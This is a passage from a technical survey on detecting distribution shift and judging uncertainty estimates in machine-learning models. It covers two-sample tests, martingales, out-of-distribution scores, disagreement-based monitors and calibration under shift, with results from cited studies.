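The first two terms measure similarity within each set, and the last measures similarity between them. With an RBF kernel of length scale 1, old inputs at 0 and 1, and new inputs at 2 and 3, the similarity within each pair is 0.61 and the average similarity between the pairs is 0.22, so the estimate is 0.61 + 0.61 − 0.44 ≈ 0.77. To judge whether a value is large, the engineer can pool the two sets, recompute the estimate on many random splits of the pool, and raise an alarm if the original value exceeds 95% of the recomputed ones.

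The kernel used in maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) determines how similar two observations are considered to be. With an RBF kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, but finite samples may not reveal differences at scales much smaller or larger than the kernel's length scale. *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) describes a common default for the length scale, the median distance between all pairs of observations.

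Distances between raw pixels are a poor guide to what an image contains, so engineers usually compress images before testing for shift. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared methods on several datasets and found that two-sample tests on the outputs of a pretrained classifier worked best. But compression can hide a shift. If day and night images produce the same distribution of outputs, no test on those outputs can separate them.

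### Domain classifiers and density ratios

Another approach is to train a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. If it beats guessing on held-out inputs, the distributions differ. With 200 held-out images, half from each set, guessing would get 50% right on average, with a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, so an accuracy of 60% gives a z-score of 2.8. The classifier can use any difference between the two sets, such as darkness or a date stamp in the corner of the image.

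The classifier also yields a density ratio. If it trains on equal numbers of old and new inputs and gives $x$ a probability $d(x)$ of being new, then

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)} \approx \frac{d(x)}{1-d(x)}$$

An image with $d(x) = 0.8$ is about four times as common in the new data as in the old. Engineers can use these ratios to reweight the old data to resemble the new. The ratio has no finite value for images that could never have occurred in the old data. The classifier also needs enough new images to learn from.

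### Sequential tests

A deployed system has to test for shift repeatedly, which makes false alarms more likely. A daily test with a 5% false alarm rate has a 95% chance of at least one false alarm within 60 days, if the days are independent. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated a standard confidence bound with a 10% error rate. The error rate stayed within 10% when they checked the bound once, but quickly exceeded it when they rechecked as data arrived. Dividing the 10% among the checks controlled the errors but made the bound much looser.

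Conformal test martingales avoid this trade-off by accumulating evidence as if a gambler were betting against the claim that nothing has changed:

1. Give each new data point a score for strangeness, such as the size of the model's error, or the distance to the nearest earlier input if there are no labels.
2. Compute a p-value, the share of scores so far that are at least as high as the new one, with ties broken at random.
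3. Multiply the gambler's wealth, which starts at 1, by $h(p) = 1 + \epsilon(p - 0.5)$. Setting $\epsilon = -1$ is a bet that p-values will be low.

If the order of the data carries no information, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average multiplier is then 1, so the gambler can't expect to profit. The probability that wealth ever reaches $c$ times its starting value is at most $1/c$, so an alarm set at 100 times the starting wealth has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, however long the system runs. If a shift brought every p-value down to about 0.1, each bet on low values would multiply wealth by 1.4, and the alarm would go off after 14 data points.

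Consecutive video frames violate the assumption about order even when nothing has shifted, so this guarantee doesn't cover them. Martingales can also miss shifts. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that wealth didn't grow when the data had shifted before the first observation, because the later points resembled the earlier ones. A slow drift that badly damaged accuracy produced much the same wealth as one that did no harm.

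Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, got better results by starting with a large calibration set from before the shift. On three tabular datasets in which the relationship between inputs and outcomes changed, their martingales raised an alarm after an average of 116 to 190 data points. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, which tracks the model's errors directly, needed 537 to 803. The two groups disagree about which method is stronger largely because they tested different conditions. Martingales did well when the change was sharp and there was plenty of earlier data for comparison, and poorly when the change was slow or came at the start.

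### Scoring a single input

Detectors for single inputs need a score that compares one input with the training data. Mahalanobis distance is usually computed from features in a late layer of a network. For an input with features $\phi(x)$, and training features with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, it is

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(\phi(x)-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x)-\mu)}$$

Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to deviations along directions in which the training features varied little. Classifiers often use a separate mean for each class and take the smallest distance. A density model instead learns $p(x)$ and treats inputs with low density as unfamiliar. A third method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input to a few numbers and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder that has learned the regularities of familiar inputs should rebuild other inputs badly, so the reconstruction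 error serves as the score.

The three scores can differ on which inputs are far away. For example, the robot trained on commands of +1 and −1 on level floors might have noise in its tilt sensor that gives the recorded gradient a standard deviation of 0.1. The density model has a narrow peak at each training command. The autoencoder stores only the command, so it always rebuilds the gradient as 0.

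| Input | Mahalanobis distance | Density | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command 1, level floor | 1 | High | 0 |
| Command 0, level floor | 0 | Near zero | 0 |
| Command 10, level floor | 10 | Near zero | 0 |
| Command 1, ramp with gradient 1 | 10 | Near zero | 1 |

Mahalanobis distance ranks the command 0 as the most typical input because it lies at the mean, even though that command never occurred. Reconstruction error detects only the ramp, since the autoencoder can reconstruct any command on a level floor. Density classifies all four inputs correctly, but this example has only two dimensions. In a standard normal distribution with 1,000 features, the density is highest at the origin, but nearly all samples lie about 32 units away. A density score would rank the origin as the most familiar input, even though it resembles none of the samples.

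*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke et al., 2022) gives another reason why density scores struggle with images. It proves that the true density ranks inputs in the same order as an ideal classifier trained to separate the training data from uniform noise. There is little reason to expect that a classifier trained to tell street scenes from static will also detect an unfamiliar kind of vehicle. Training against more realistic OOD images helps, but, as with the "undefined" label, only for inputs that resemble those images.

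The engineer must also choose a threshold. A detector that flags 1% of familiar frames will produce a false alarm about every three seconds on average if the camera runs at 30 frames a second. Controllers therefore seldom act on a single flagged frame.

Being far from the training data is also different from being outside the conditions a system was designed for. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates this with a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the intended conditions, while a rare European sign is within them, but the model may not have learned it because few training images contained it. The model may also have failed to learn other signs because of how it was trained, and comparing inputs with the training data wouldn't reveal those.

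### Missed changes and needless alarms

Detecting a pure concept shift, such as the robot's motor fault, requires data on outcomes. No test that uses only inputs can detect it, because the input distribution can stay exactly the same.

Tests on inputs also flag harmless changes. More data makes this worse, because a shift of 0.02 standard deviations over 40,000 independent frames gives the same z-score of 4 as the earlier shift did over 400. It is often hard to guess which changes matter. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network on clean handwritten digits and then altered the test images in several ways. Slightly shifting and distorting the digits was arguably the least disruptive change to a human eye, but it was the only one that consistently raised the network's error above their limit.

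*Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) measured how often drift detectors flagged harmless shifts and missed harmful ones, using a model that estimates properties of radio channels. The researchers set each detector to a 5% false alarm rate on one familiar type of channel. A detector based on the network's internal activations flagged 59% of windows from a type missing from the training data, although the model's error there was between 0.99 and 1.09 times its usual level. An input-based detector flagged 43% of windows from another harmless type, but only 13% from a version of the familiar channel on which the model did very badly. A monitor that estimated the model's error flagged 82% of harmful windows and 9% of harmless ones. Averaging over five windows improved these rates to 96% and 8%, but raised the two drift detectors' alarm rates on harmless windows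 to 60% and 53%.

### Tracking a model's errors with some labels

Where some true outcomes become available, an engineer can test for harm directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas compute an upper bound $U$ on the model's error rate under the old conditions and a lower bound $L_t$ on its average error rate since deployment. They raise an alarm when

$$L_t > U + \epsilon_{\text{tol}}$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{tol}}$ is the largest increase they are willing to ignore. The lower bound is built to hold at all times at once, so they can check it after every label. Suppose a detector was wrong on 10% of familiar images, with a margin of 2.5 percentage points for sampling error, and the tolerance is 5 points. The alarm goes off once the data show that the new error rate is above 17.5%. This rule covers covariate and concept shift alike, since only the errors matter.

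Labels are usually scarce, so *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) supplements them with labels from a second model. Suppose the second model's labels imply that the deployed model has an error rate of 20% on the unlabelled images. On the few images with true labels, the deployed model's real error rate is 25%, but the second model's labels imply 18%. Adding the 7-point difference corrects the estimate to 27%. This correction removes the second model's bias on average, whatever that model's quality, but a poor model makes the estimate noisier.

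The test used one true label and 15 unlabelled images per time step, with noise gradually added to the images. The average error passed the limit at step 600. The method using both true labels and unlabelled images raised an alarm at about step 760, and the method using only true labels did so at about step 800. A method using no true labels raised no alarm during the test. Using the unlabelled images as well as the true labels shortened the delay by about a fifth. Most of the remaining delay comes from the need for strong evidence and from averaging over the whole period since deployment, which dilutes recent errors with earlier successes.

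Prinster and colleagues also try to identify the cause of an alarm. They run one martingale on the inputs alone and a second on the model's errors. When the first detects a change, they train a domain classifier and use its density ratios to reweight the calibration scores used to compute the second martingale's p-values. If the relationship between inputs and outcomes is unchanged and the ratios are accurate, the second martingale should stay low.

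| Martingale on inputs | Reweighted martingale on errors | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | Mild covariate shift |
| Alarm | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme for reweighting |
| No alarm | Alarm | Concept shift |

In one test on medical spending data, a covariate shift made the model's prediction intervals contain the true outcome more often than their 90% target. An ordinary martingale still raised an alarm, but the reweighted one did not. The diagnosis is less reliable when two changes happen at once. If night falls as the road freezes, both martingales may raise an alarm, and someone using the table would attribute the failure to covariate shift alone, even though ice partly caused it.

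### Disagreement-based tests

Without labels, one can still test whether the training data determine the model's answers on the new inputs. Ginsberg and colleagues do this in a test called the Detectron, which deliberately trains classifiers to contradict the deployed model $f$:

1. Train a new classifier to fit the original training data while giving different answers from $f$ on a small batch of new, unlabelled inputs.
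2. Remove the inputs on which it succeeded in disagreeing and train another on the rest, up to a total of five classifiers.
3. Record the share of the batch on which at least one classifier disagreed with $f$.
4. Do the same for 100 batches of familiar inputs that $f$ wasn't trained on. Raise an alarm if the new batch's disagreement rate is higher than 95% of theirs.

The training loss gives disagreement on each new input a weight of $1/(N+1)$, where $N$ is the number of new inputs in the batch. With 50 new inputs, disagreeing on all of them has a total weight of 50/51, slightly less than agreeing on one more training example. The classifiers should therefore disagree with $f$ on new inputs only where they can still agree with it on the training data.

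Disagreement between models is a measure of epistemic uncertainty. An ordinary ensemble shows disagreement only if different random starts produce it, whereas the Detectron searches for it. In a test on tissue images from several hospitals, with 50 images from a new hospital, the disagreement of an ordinary ensemble detected the shift in 13% of trials, and the Detectron's in 96%.

A second version of the Detectron compares the entropy of the classifiers' average prediction on new and familiar inputs. The table shows how often this version and four alternatives detected a shift with 10 and with 50 new inputs, at a 5% false alarm rate. The photographs come from a later attempt to recreate CIFAR-10, and the heart disease records from different hospitals.

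| Method | Photographs (10 / 50) | Tissue images (10 / 50) | Heart disease records (10 / 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron, entropy | 35% / 92% | 97% / 100% | 45% / 100% |
| Ordinary ensemble, entropy | 33% / 68% | 14% / 82% | 13% / 64% |
| Domain classifier | 3% / 4% | 11% / 59% | 15% / 98% |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 24% / 5% | 42% / 69% | 9% / 27% |
| Mahalanobis distance, relative version | 5% / 4% | 16% / 89% | 11% / 66% |

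The domain classifier did no better than chance on the photographs, presumably because 50 images are too few to learn such a subtle difference. All three shifts reduce the deployed model's accuracy, so these results show that the Detectron detects harmful shifts from few inputs, but not that it ignores harmless ones.

The Detectron handles only classifiers, but the earlier robot models show how this approach can go wrong. After 9,999 runs on level floors, all the lines that fit the data give similar answers at a command of 10, so the test would raise no alarm even if the true relation had the extra cubic term. Ginsberg and colleagues acknowledge that the test may miss harmful shifts when the model family is too restricted. On a ramp, by contrast, the data are consistent with any effect of the gradient, so the test would raise an alarm even if the model's prediction were correct. *Sequential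 Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) raises the same objection for classifiers, since a different boundary may fit the training data equally well but disagree with the deployed model on new inputs that the deployed model classifies correctly.

#### Cheaper monitors

The Detectron needs the original training data and a new round of training for each batch it tests. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces a monitor called D3M that avoids both. The deployed network is given a Bayesian last layer, so it outputs a distribution over class scores. For each batch, D3M draws many sets of predictions from this distribution and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the network's average prediction. It raises an alarm if this rate is unusually high compared with the rates for batches of familiar inputs.

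With 50 inputs, D3M detected the shift in 74% of trials on the photographs, 99% on the tissue images and 69% on the heart disease records. The heart disease figure had a standard deviation of 33 points between training runs. Nguyen and colleagues' comparison with Detectron favours D3M, because they allowed a 10% false alarm rate, while their Detectron results match those that Ginsberg and colleagues had published for a 5% rate.

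D3M also separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty less cleanly. Varying only the last layer produced too little disagreement, so Nguyen and colleagues draw each predicted label at random from the class probabilities. If every version of the network gives an input a 50% chance of belonging to each of two classes, the predicted labels will disagree half the time, although that uncertainty is aleatoric. A new batch with more ambiguous images could therefore trigger an alarm even if the network had no epistemic uncertainty about them.

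Nguyen and colleagues tested a harmless shift with a model that used hospital records to predict whether patients would die within 14 days. They trained the model on data from before 2018 and monitored it on each later half-year. Its performance barely changed, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods. When they trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data, performance fell clearly and every method raised the alarm.

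## Do uncertainty estimates reveal shift in perception models?

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia and colleagues (2019) tested how reliable the uncertainty estimates of image classifiers are under distribution shift. They trained classifiers on clean photographs, then tested them on images with increasingly strong blur, noise and other corruptions. They measured accuracy and calibration, which is how closely a classifier's confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated classifier is right on about 80% of the images to which it gives a confidence of 0.8. As the corruption grew, accuracy fell, and calibration worsened for every method they tried, but least for deep ensembles. Good calibration on clean images was a poor predictor of calibration on corrupted ones.

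Besides calibration, engineers may want an uncertainty score to detect novelty, by being higher on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, or to rank errors, by being higher on wrong predictions than on right ones. Benchmarks often mix these three targets, but a score can meet any one of them and miss the other two. The table describes three invented classifiers, trained on daytime images and tested on equal numbers of day and night images. Confidence is the highest class probability, and low confidence counts as high uncertainty.

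| Accuracy by day and by night | Confidence | AUROC for detecting night images | AUROC for ranking errors at night | Average confidence minus accuracy at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 50% | 0.9 on every day image, 0.8 on every night image | 1.0 | 0.5 | 30 points |
| 90% and 90% | 0.99 when right, 0.98 when wrong | 0.5 | 1.0 | 9 points |
| 90% and 90% | 0.9 on every image | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 points |

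For perception models, the evidence best supports using uncertainty to rank predictions by how likely they are to be wrong, although this ranking can become much less accurate under severe shift. Uncertainty also works well for detecting inputs that are very unlike the training data, but it is unreliable for detecting subtler changes. The evidence is weakest for the claim that uncertainty estimates stay calibrated under shift.

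### Calibration after a shift

Later studies also found that calibration worsens on corrupted images, but ensembles didn't always come out ahead. Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, trained five networks to recognise facial expressions. They measured expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

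$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$, out of $N$ in total. At the highest level of corruption, a single network's accuracy fell from 85.1% to 60.8%, and its calibration error rose to 0.269. Temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by one number fitted on held-out data, cut the error to 0.151. The ensemble's error was slightly higher, at 0.170, even though an ensemble takes much more computation. With either method, confidence still differed from accuracy by about 15 percentage points or more on average.

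A model can stay calibrated under a shift that reduces its accuracy. Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, trained a network to mark blood vessels in photographs of the retina, then tested it on two other collections with different cameras and patients. The Dice score, which measures the overlap between the marked and true vessels on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.791 to about 0.73 on both. Calibration error also fell slightly, from 0.043 to 0.038 and 0.035. However, this error is averaged over all pixels, and vessels cover only 10–15% of them in such images, so it could be low even if the network is poorly calibrated on the vessels.

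To stay calibrated, a model has to become less confident as it becomes less accurate. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (Müller, Rögelein and Stache, 2026) compares three object detectors on ordinary photographs and on COCO-O, a collection that shows familiar kinds of object in bad weather, paintings, handmade models, cartoons, sketches and tattoos. The table gives the detectors' results with Monte Carlo dropout. The entropy is computed from the averaged prediction, so it includes aleatoric uncertainty.

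| Detector | Mean average precision, photographs | Mean average precision, tattoos | Entropy, photographs | Entropy, tattoos | Rise in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.270 | 0.064 | 0.796 | 1.569 | 97% |
| YOLOv8x | 0.499 | 0.156 | 0.00920 | 0.01121 | 22% |
| RT-DETRx | 0.449 | 0.137 | 0.0936 | 0.1247 | 33% |

Mean average precision fell by 76% for Faster R-CNN and by 69% for the other two models. Faster R-CNN's entropy nearly doubled, while YOLOv8x's rose by only about a fifth, which Müller and colleagues interpret as a sign of overconfidence. YOLOv8x's entropy also didn't closely track its drops in precision. Its precision was 0.382 on paintings and 0.261 on handmade models, but its entropy was almost identical (0.01026 and 0.01024).

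Part of the difference between detectors may come from how entropy was calculated. Faster R-CNN outputs one probability distribution over all the classes. The other two output a separate yes-or-no probability for each class, and their score is the average of the entropies of these probabilities. With 80 classes, the average can't exceed 1/80, or 0.0125 bits, if only one class is in doubt. YOLOv8x was already at 0.0092 bits on ordinary photographs, which left little room for doubt about a single class to raise the score.

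The entropy also covers only the objects that a detector reports, so a pedestrian it misses completely does not raise the average. A detector can therefore fail badly on an unfamiliar scene while its average entropy stays low.

### Ambiguous familiar images and confident unfamiliar ones

Li and colleagues tested how often uncertainty about the label fails to reveal that an image is unfamiliar. They took 14 networks trained on ImageNet and set each threshold so that the network accepted 95% of familiar images. The unfamiliar images came from ImageNet-OOD (object classes missing from the training data), iNaturalist (photographs of living species) and Textures (surfaces and patterns).

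The networks accepted 66.5% of the unfamiliar images on average when the score was the highest class probability. They accepted over 60% when the score was instead the entropy of the prediction, the largest raw class score or an energy score that combines all the raw class scores. The choice of network mattered more than the choice of score. On ImageNet-OOD, a small network called ResNet-18 accepted 83.2% of the images using the highest class probability, while ViT-G/14, a very large vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, accepted 56.2%.

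Some of these mistakes happen because many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so more than one label could be correct. The networks were much less certain about these photographs than about other familiar images. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was around 0.6. A stricter threshold would catch more unfamiliar images, but it would also reject many of these familiar ones.

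Other mistakes happen because networks can be confident about images unlike anything in their training data. Every score tested performed close to chance on the striped patterns in the Textures dataset, because the networks were about as confident about stripes as about familiar photographs. A small network trained to separate cars from trucks had nearly the same range of confidence on pictures of dogs as on pictures of trucks.

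Text classifiers can fail in the same way. Li and colleagues tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another and was 96.3% accurate on familiar data. For all four scores, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar sentence pairs also accepted at least 95% of pairs from a dataset of image captions, so at that threshold the scores did not help distinguish the caption pairs from familiar ones.

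The image tests all involve semantic shift. They are strong evidence against relying on confidence to detect new kinds of object. They give less information about shifts such as nightfall or rain, when the correct label is still among the model's options and lower confidence may reflect difficulty in choosing it.

### What the features leave out

Distance-based detectors depend on the features the network has learned. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks. It was 95% accurate, but it gave dogs nearly the same features as cats because nothing in its training required it to distinguish them. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537.

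To estimate the best result any feature score could achieve, the researchers trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from labeled features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector has no such examples of the shift it will meet. The researchers treat the gap between the oracle's AUROC on new images and a perfect score of 1 as error that no feature score can remove. On ImageNet-OOD, this gap was still over 0.05 for ViT-G/14. A nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses, so the gap is better read as an estimate than as a strict limit.

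Mahalanobis distance did considerably worse than the oracle because it includes many features that are irrelevant to the shift. Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar images to choose a smaller set of feature directions, which raised the method's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average and closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle for two smaller vision transformers. But the 32 directions that improved detection of ImageNet-OOD for one of these transformers worsened its detection of Textures and iNaturalist. An engineer therefore can't choose the best directions without knowing which shift the system will encounter.

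Adding the confidence and feature-distance scores helped some networks on Textures but gave no clear advantage on the other two collections. The sum can't help when an unfamiliar image has the same features as a familiar one, because the network computes its class probabilities from those features.

Bigger networks and broader pretraining help models detect unfamiliar images. In a comparison of 54 networks, those with higher accuracy on ImageNet generally detected them better. Some of the best detection scores came from several networks trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that supplied the images for ImageNet-OOD. These networks scored much higher than equally accurate ones, probably because the supposedly unfamiliar images resembled ones they had already seen.

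### Does epistemic uncertainty do better?

Epistemic uncertainty could help distinguish ambiguous familiar images from unfamiliar ones, because the members of an ensemble can all agree that an image is ambiguous. Inoshita and Ueno tested this with a dataset in which ten people had voted on the facial expression in each photograph, so they could measure ambiguity without relying on the model. The ensemble's aleatoric estimate had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the voters' disagreement, and its epistemic estimate had a correlation of 0.59, so ambiguous faces tended to have high uncertainty of both kinds.

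The epistemic estimate was also barely better than the aleatoric estimate at detecting corrupted images, with an average AUROC of 0.599 against 0.587. At the highest severity of five main types of corruption, it reached 0.699, compared with 0.663 for a single network's confidence. The single network's confidence did better when a block covered the centre of the face.

On real images, the epistemic estimate detected a large shift better than a small one. It separated 176 pictures without a face from the familiar photographs with an AUROC of 0.754, but for a second collection of faces the AUROC was 0.538, close to guessing. Inoshita and Ueno consider the lower value desirable because the two face collections were fairly similar, with a maximum mean discrepancy less than half of that produced by strong noise. But the network was right on only about 71% of the new faces, while the ensemble had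 been right on 85.7% of the original test images. The error rate roughly doubled even though the estimate barely separated the two collections. Differences in how expressions were labeled in the two collections may explain some of the increase.

They also tested whether the two estimates could support different actions, rejecting images with high epistemic uncertainty and keeping those that were merely ambiguous. At a threshold that rejected 70% of corrupted images, this kept 18% of the ambiguous familiar faces, compared with 9.8% when using a single network's confidence. Even with separate estimates, the system rejected more than four-fifths of the faces it was supposed to keep.

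Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, report more favourable results. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and compared three ways to measure disagreement between predictions. Alongside mutual information, they tried the average squared difference from the mean prediction and a measure that counts only disagreement about the most likely class. The table gives the AUROC for a five-member ensemble:

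| Unfamiliar images | Mutual information | Squared difference | Most likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 other classes of small photograph | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| Scenes and places | 0.856 | 0.846 | 0.758 |
| House numbers | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.776 |

Mutual information also ranked first with Monte Carlo dropout, with the Laplace approximation, and for networks trained on ImageNet or food images. The measure based on the most likely class misses much of the disagreement between members. If one member gives "cat" a probability of 0.51 and another gives it 0.99, the measure is zero because both choose "cat".

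These results are good evidence for choosing mutual information over the other two measures of epistemic uncertainty. They don't show that it detects shift better than total entropy or ordinary confidence, because the comparison didn't include those scores. Hofman and colleagues caution that the results depend on the shift. For a network trained on ImageNet with Monte Carlo dropout, the AUROC was 0.969 on house numbers but only 0.711 on ImageNet-O, a set of photographs researchers selected for fooling an earlier classifier.

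Li and colleagues predicted that epistemic uncertainty would become worse at detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs as familiar data accumulate. To test this, they trained a new last layer on the fixed features of a pretrained network to separate airplanes, dogs and trucks, and used a Laplace approximation to represent uncertainty in that layer's weights. As the training set grew, the range of plausible weights narrowed and OOD detection got worse, approaching the performance of a network with a single set of weights. The extra data gradually removed the benefit of modelling epistemic uncertainty.

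This supports their argument, but in a narrow setting, because only the last layer could vary. They also plotted the highest class probability instead of isolating the disagreement between plausible weights. Fellaji and Pennerath had found the opposite pattern in ensembles of wide networks, which detected unfamiliar pictures better when trained on many images than on few. Adding familiar training data can improve the features and also make the weights more certain, but a last layer on fixed features can only show the second effect.

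### Training with unfamiliar examples

Outlier exposure tries to make a network uncertain about unfamiliar images by including some in training. The network minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{in}}}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}}\big[\ell(f(x'), u)\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the usual classification loss and $u$ gives every class the same probability. The first term favours correct answers on familiar images, and the second favours complete uncertainty on the outliers. The setting $\alpha$ controls the balance between them.

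Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with $\alpha = 0.5$ and a separate collection of photographs as outliers. This improved detection on most of the test sets with new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs. It also reduced accuracy on covariate-shifted images of the familiar classes by over 10% compared with ordinary training.

Training a network to be uncertain about a broad range of unusual images can also make it uncertain about unusual views of familiar objects. This matters for a robot that has to keep working in changing conditions. Whether the training is worthwhile depends on whether the system will more often encounter new objects or familiar ones in new conditions.

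Adding an extra class for unfamiliar images has similar limits. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third, "unseen" class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the unseen class but failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups or skyscrapers.

### Generative models

Generative models learn the distribution of the inputs, so they avoid label uncertainty. But Li and colleagues show that a better model of the familiar data can be worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. In their example, familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow normal distributions with variance 1 and means of 0 and 2, respectively. The model is also a normal distribution with variance 1, but its mean $\mu$ is adjustable, and it classifies low-density inputs as unfamiliar.

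With $\mu = 0$, the model describes the familiar data perfectly. But it gives −2 and 2 the same density, although −2 is almost certainly familiar and 2 is probably not, and its AUROC is 0.86. As $\mu$ moves towards minus infinity, the model describes the familiar data increasingly badly, but its density falls steadily from left to right across the inputs. The AUROC rises towards 0.92, the highest that any score can reach in this example. The best detector depends on where the unfamiliar inputs lie, which we can't learn from the familiar data.

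The same conflict appears with real images. The Mahalanobis distance method fits a Gaussian to the features of each class. When Li and colleagues gradually replaced the fitted covariance with one that treats every feature alike, the model fit ImageNet less well but got steadily better at detecting ImageNet-OOD. They also trained density models of different sizes on pictures of celebrities' faces. Models that fit the faces better weren't consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images.

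A diffusion model, which generates images by learning to remove noise, also gave mixed results when its training loss was used as a score for unfamiliarity. With a model trained on ImageNet, the score worked reasonably well on iNaturalist but failed badly on Textures. The model could often remove noise from texture images accurately, even though it had never trained on them, so its loss on them stayed low.

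A density also depends on how finely the model divides up familiar things. Suppose half the training images are dogs, spread evenly over 1,000 breeds, and half are cats, spread evenly over 10. A model that learns the frequency of each breed will give each dog breed a probability 100 times lower than each cat breed, so every dog will look less familiar than every cat. Li and colleagues suggest modelling only the features that matter for the intended use, which requires the engineer to decide in advance which differences should count as a shift.

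### Ranking errors

To avoid errors, a system should discard the predictions that are most likely to be wrong, whatever the cause. Hofman and colleagues prove that discarding predictions in order of expected loss, highest first, gives the lowest average loss on the rest. The model's total uncertainty is its own estimate of that expected loss. Ranking by epistemic uncertainty alone can give the wrong order. Suppose two ensemble members both give one of two classes a probability of 0.5 for one image, and give it 0.95 and 0.55 for another. Epistemic uncertainty is zero for the first image and 0.17 bits for the second, so the system would discard the second prediction first. But according to the ensemble's average, the chance of an error is 50% on the first image and 25% on the second.

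Their experiments agree with the theory. On a dataset of forest types, they discarded increasing shares of the predictions and averaged the error rate over all the shares. The average was 0.204 when they discarded by total uncertainty, 0.225 by aleatoric uncertainty and 0.233 by epistemic uncertainty. Inoshita and Ueno similarly found that a single network's confidence worked better than epistemic uncertainty for discarding errors on faces. However, the forest test involved no deliberate shift, and the proof assumes that the model estimates its expected loss correctly, which it may not do under a shift.

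Maganti used the retinal images to test whether the ranking holds under a shift. The AUROC in this table is the chance that a wrongly labelled pixel has higher uncertainty than a correctly labelled one. The two experiments started from different baselines, so each shift should be compared with the first row of its own experiment.

| Experiment | Test images | Dice score | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
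| New collections | Familiar collection | 0.791 | 0.850 |
| New collections | First new collection | 0.727 | 0.846 |
| New collections | Second new collection | 0.726 | 0.835 |
| Noise and blur | Clean | 0.764 | 0.765 |
| Noise and blur | Mild | 0.517 | 0.648 |
| Noise and blur | Strong | 0.186 | 0.655 |

On the new collections, the network made more mistakes, but its uncertainty identified them almost as well as before. However, even mild noise and blur lowered the AUROC to 0.648. Sending the most uncertain pixels to a human reviewer cut the error rate among the remaining pixels by 45.6% on clean images, but by only 7.9% with mild noise and blur. These results contradict Maganti's conclusion that the uncertainty is most reliable on unfamiliar data, where people need it most.

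The familiar test set had only 20 images, and the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.83 depending on which images Maganti used to train the network. The small differences between collections therefore mean little, but the drop under noise and blur is too large to be easily explained by this variation.

Flipping and rotating each image and measuring how much the predictions changed gave the best ranking on clean images, with an AUROC of 0.881, against 0.833 for a five-member ensemble and 0.722 for Monte Carlo dropout. Maganti attributes the advantage to errors in thin vessels and at vessel edges, where predictions are sensitive to small changes in the image. The method can't flag a thin vessel that the network confidently labels as background in every version of the image. Temperature scaling slightly worsened calibration in this study and left the ranking unchanged, since it rescales the probabilities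 without reordering them.

In camera pose regression, a network estimates a camera's position and orientation from a single image, and its error can reach tens of metres. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Absolute Pose Regression* (Zangeneh, Dekel and colleagues, 2025) estimates uncertainty by generating possible poses for an image and calculating how likely they are under the distribution learned in training. Across 18 scenes, the rank correlation between this estimate and the position error averaged 0.45, compared with 0.12 for a method based on Monte Carlo dropout. The estimate's correlation in individual scenes ranged from 0.06 to 0.76.

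Their hardest test used one route through a university campus for training and another for testing. The routes only partly overlapped, and the lighting was very different. The median position error was about 24 metres, and the correlation between uncertainty and error was 0.62. Uncertainty generally increased with error while errors were small, but then stopped rising, an effect that Zangeneh and colleagues call "numbing". When they removed errors above 50 metres, the correlation rose to 0.75. A robot couldn't apply that filter, because it wouldn't know its true position.

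They suggest that, once an image is far enough from the training data, the model can no longer distinguish one unfamiliar place from another. A robot could still use a score that levels off at a high value to reject a pose estimate, but not to determine whether the estimate was wrong by 60 metres or by 200.

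## Do uncertainty estimates reveal shift in dynamics models and robot policies?

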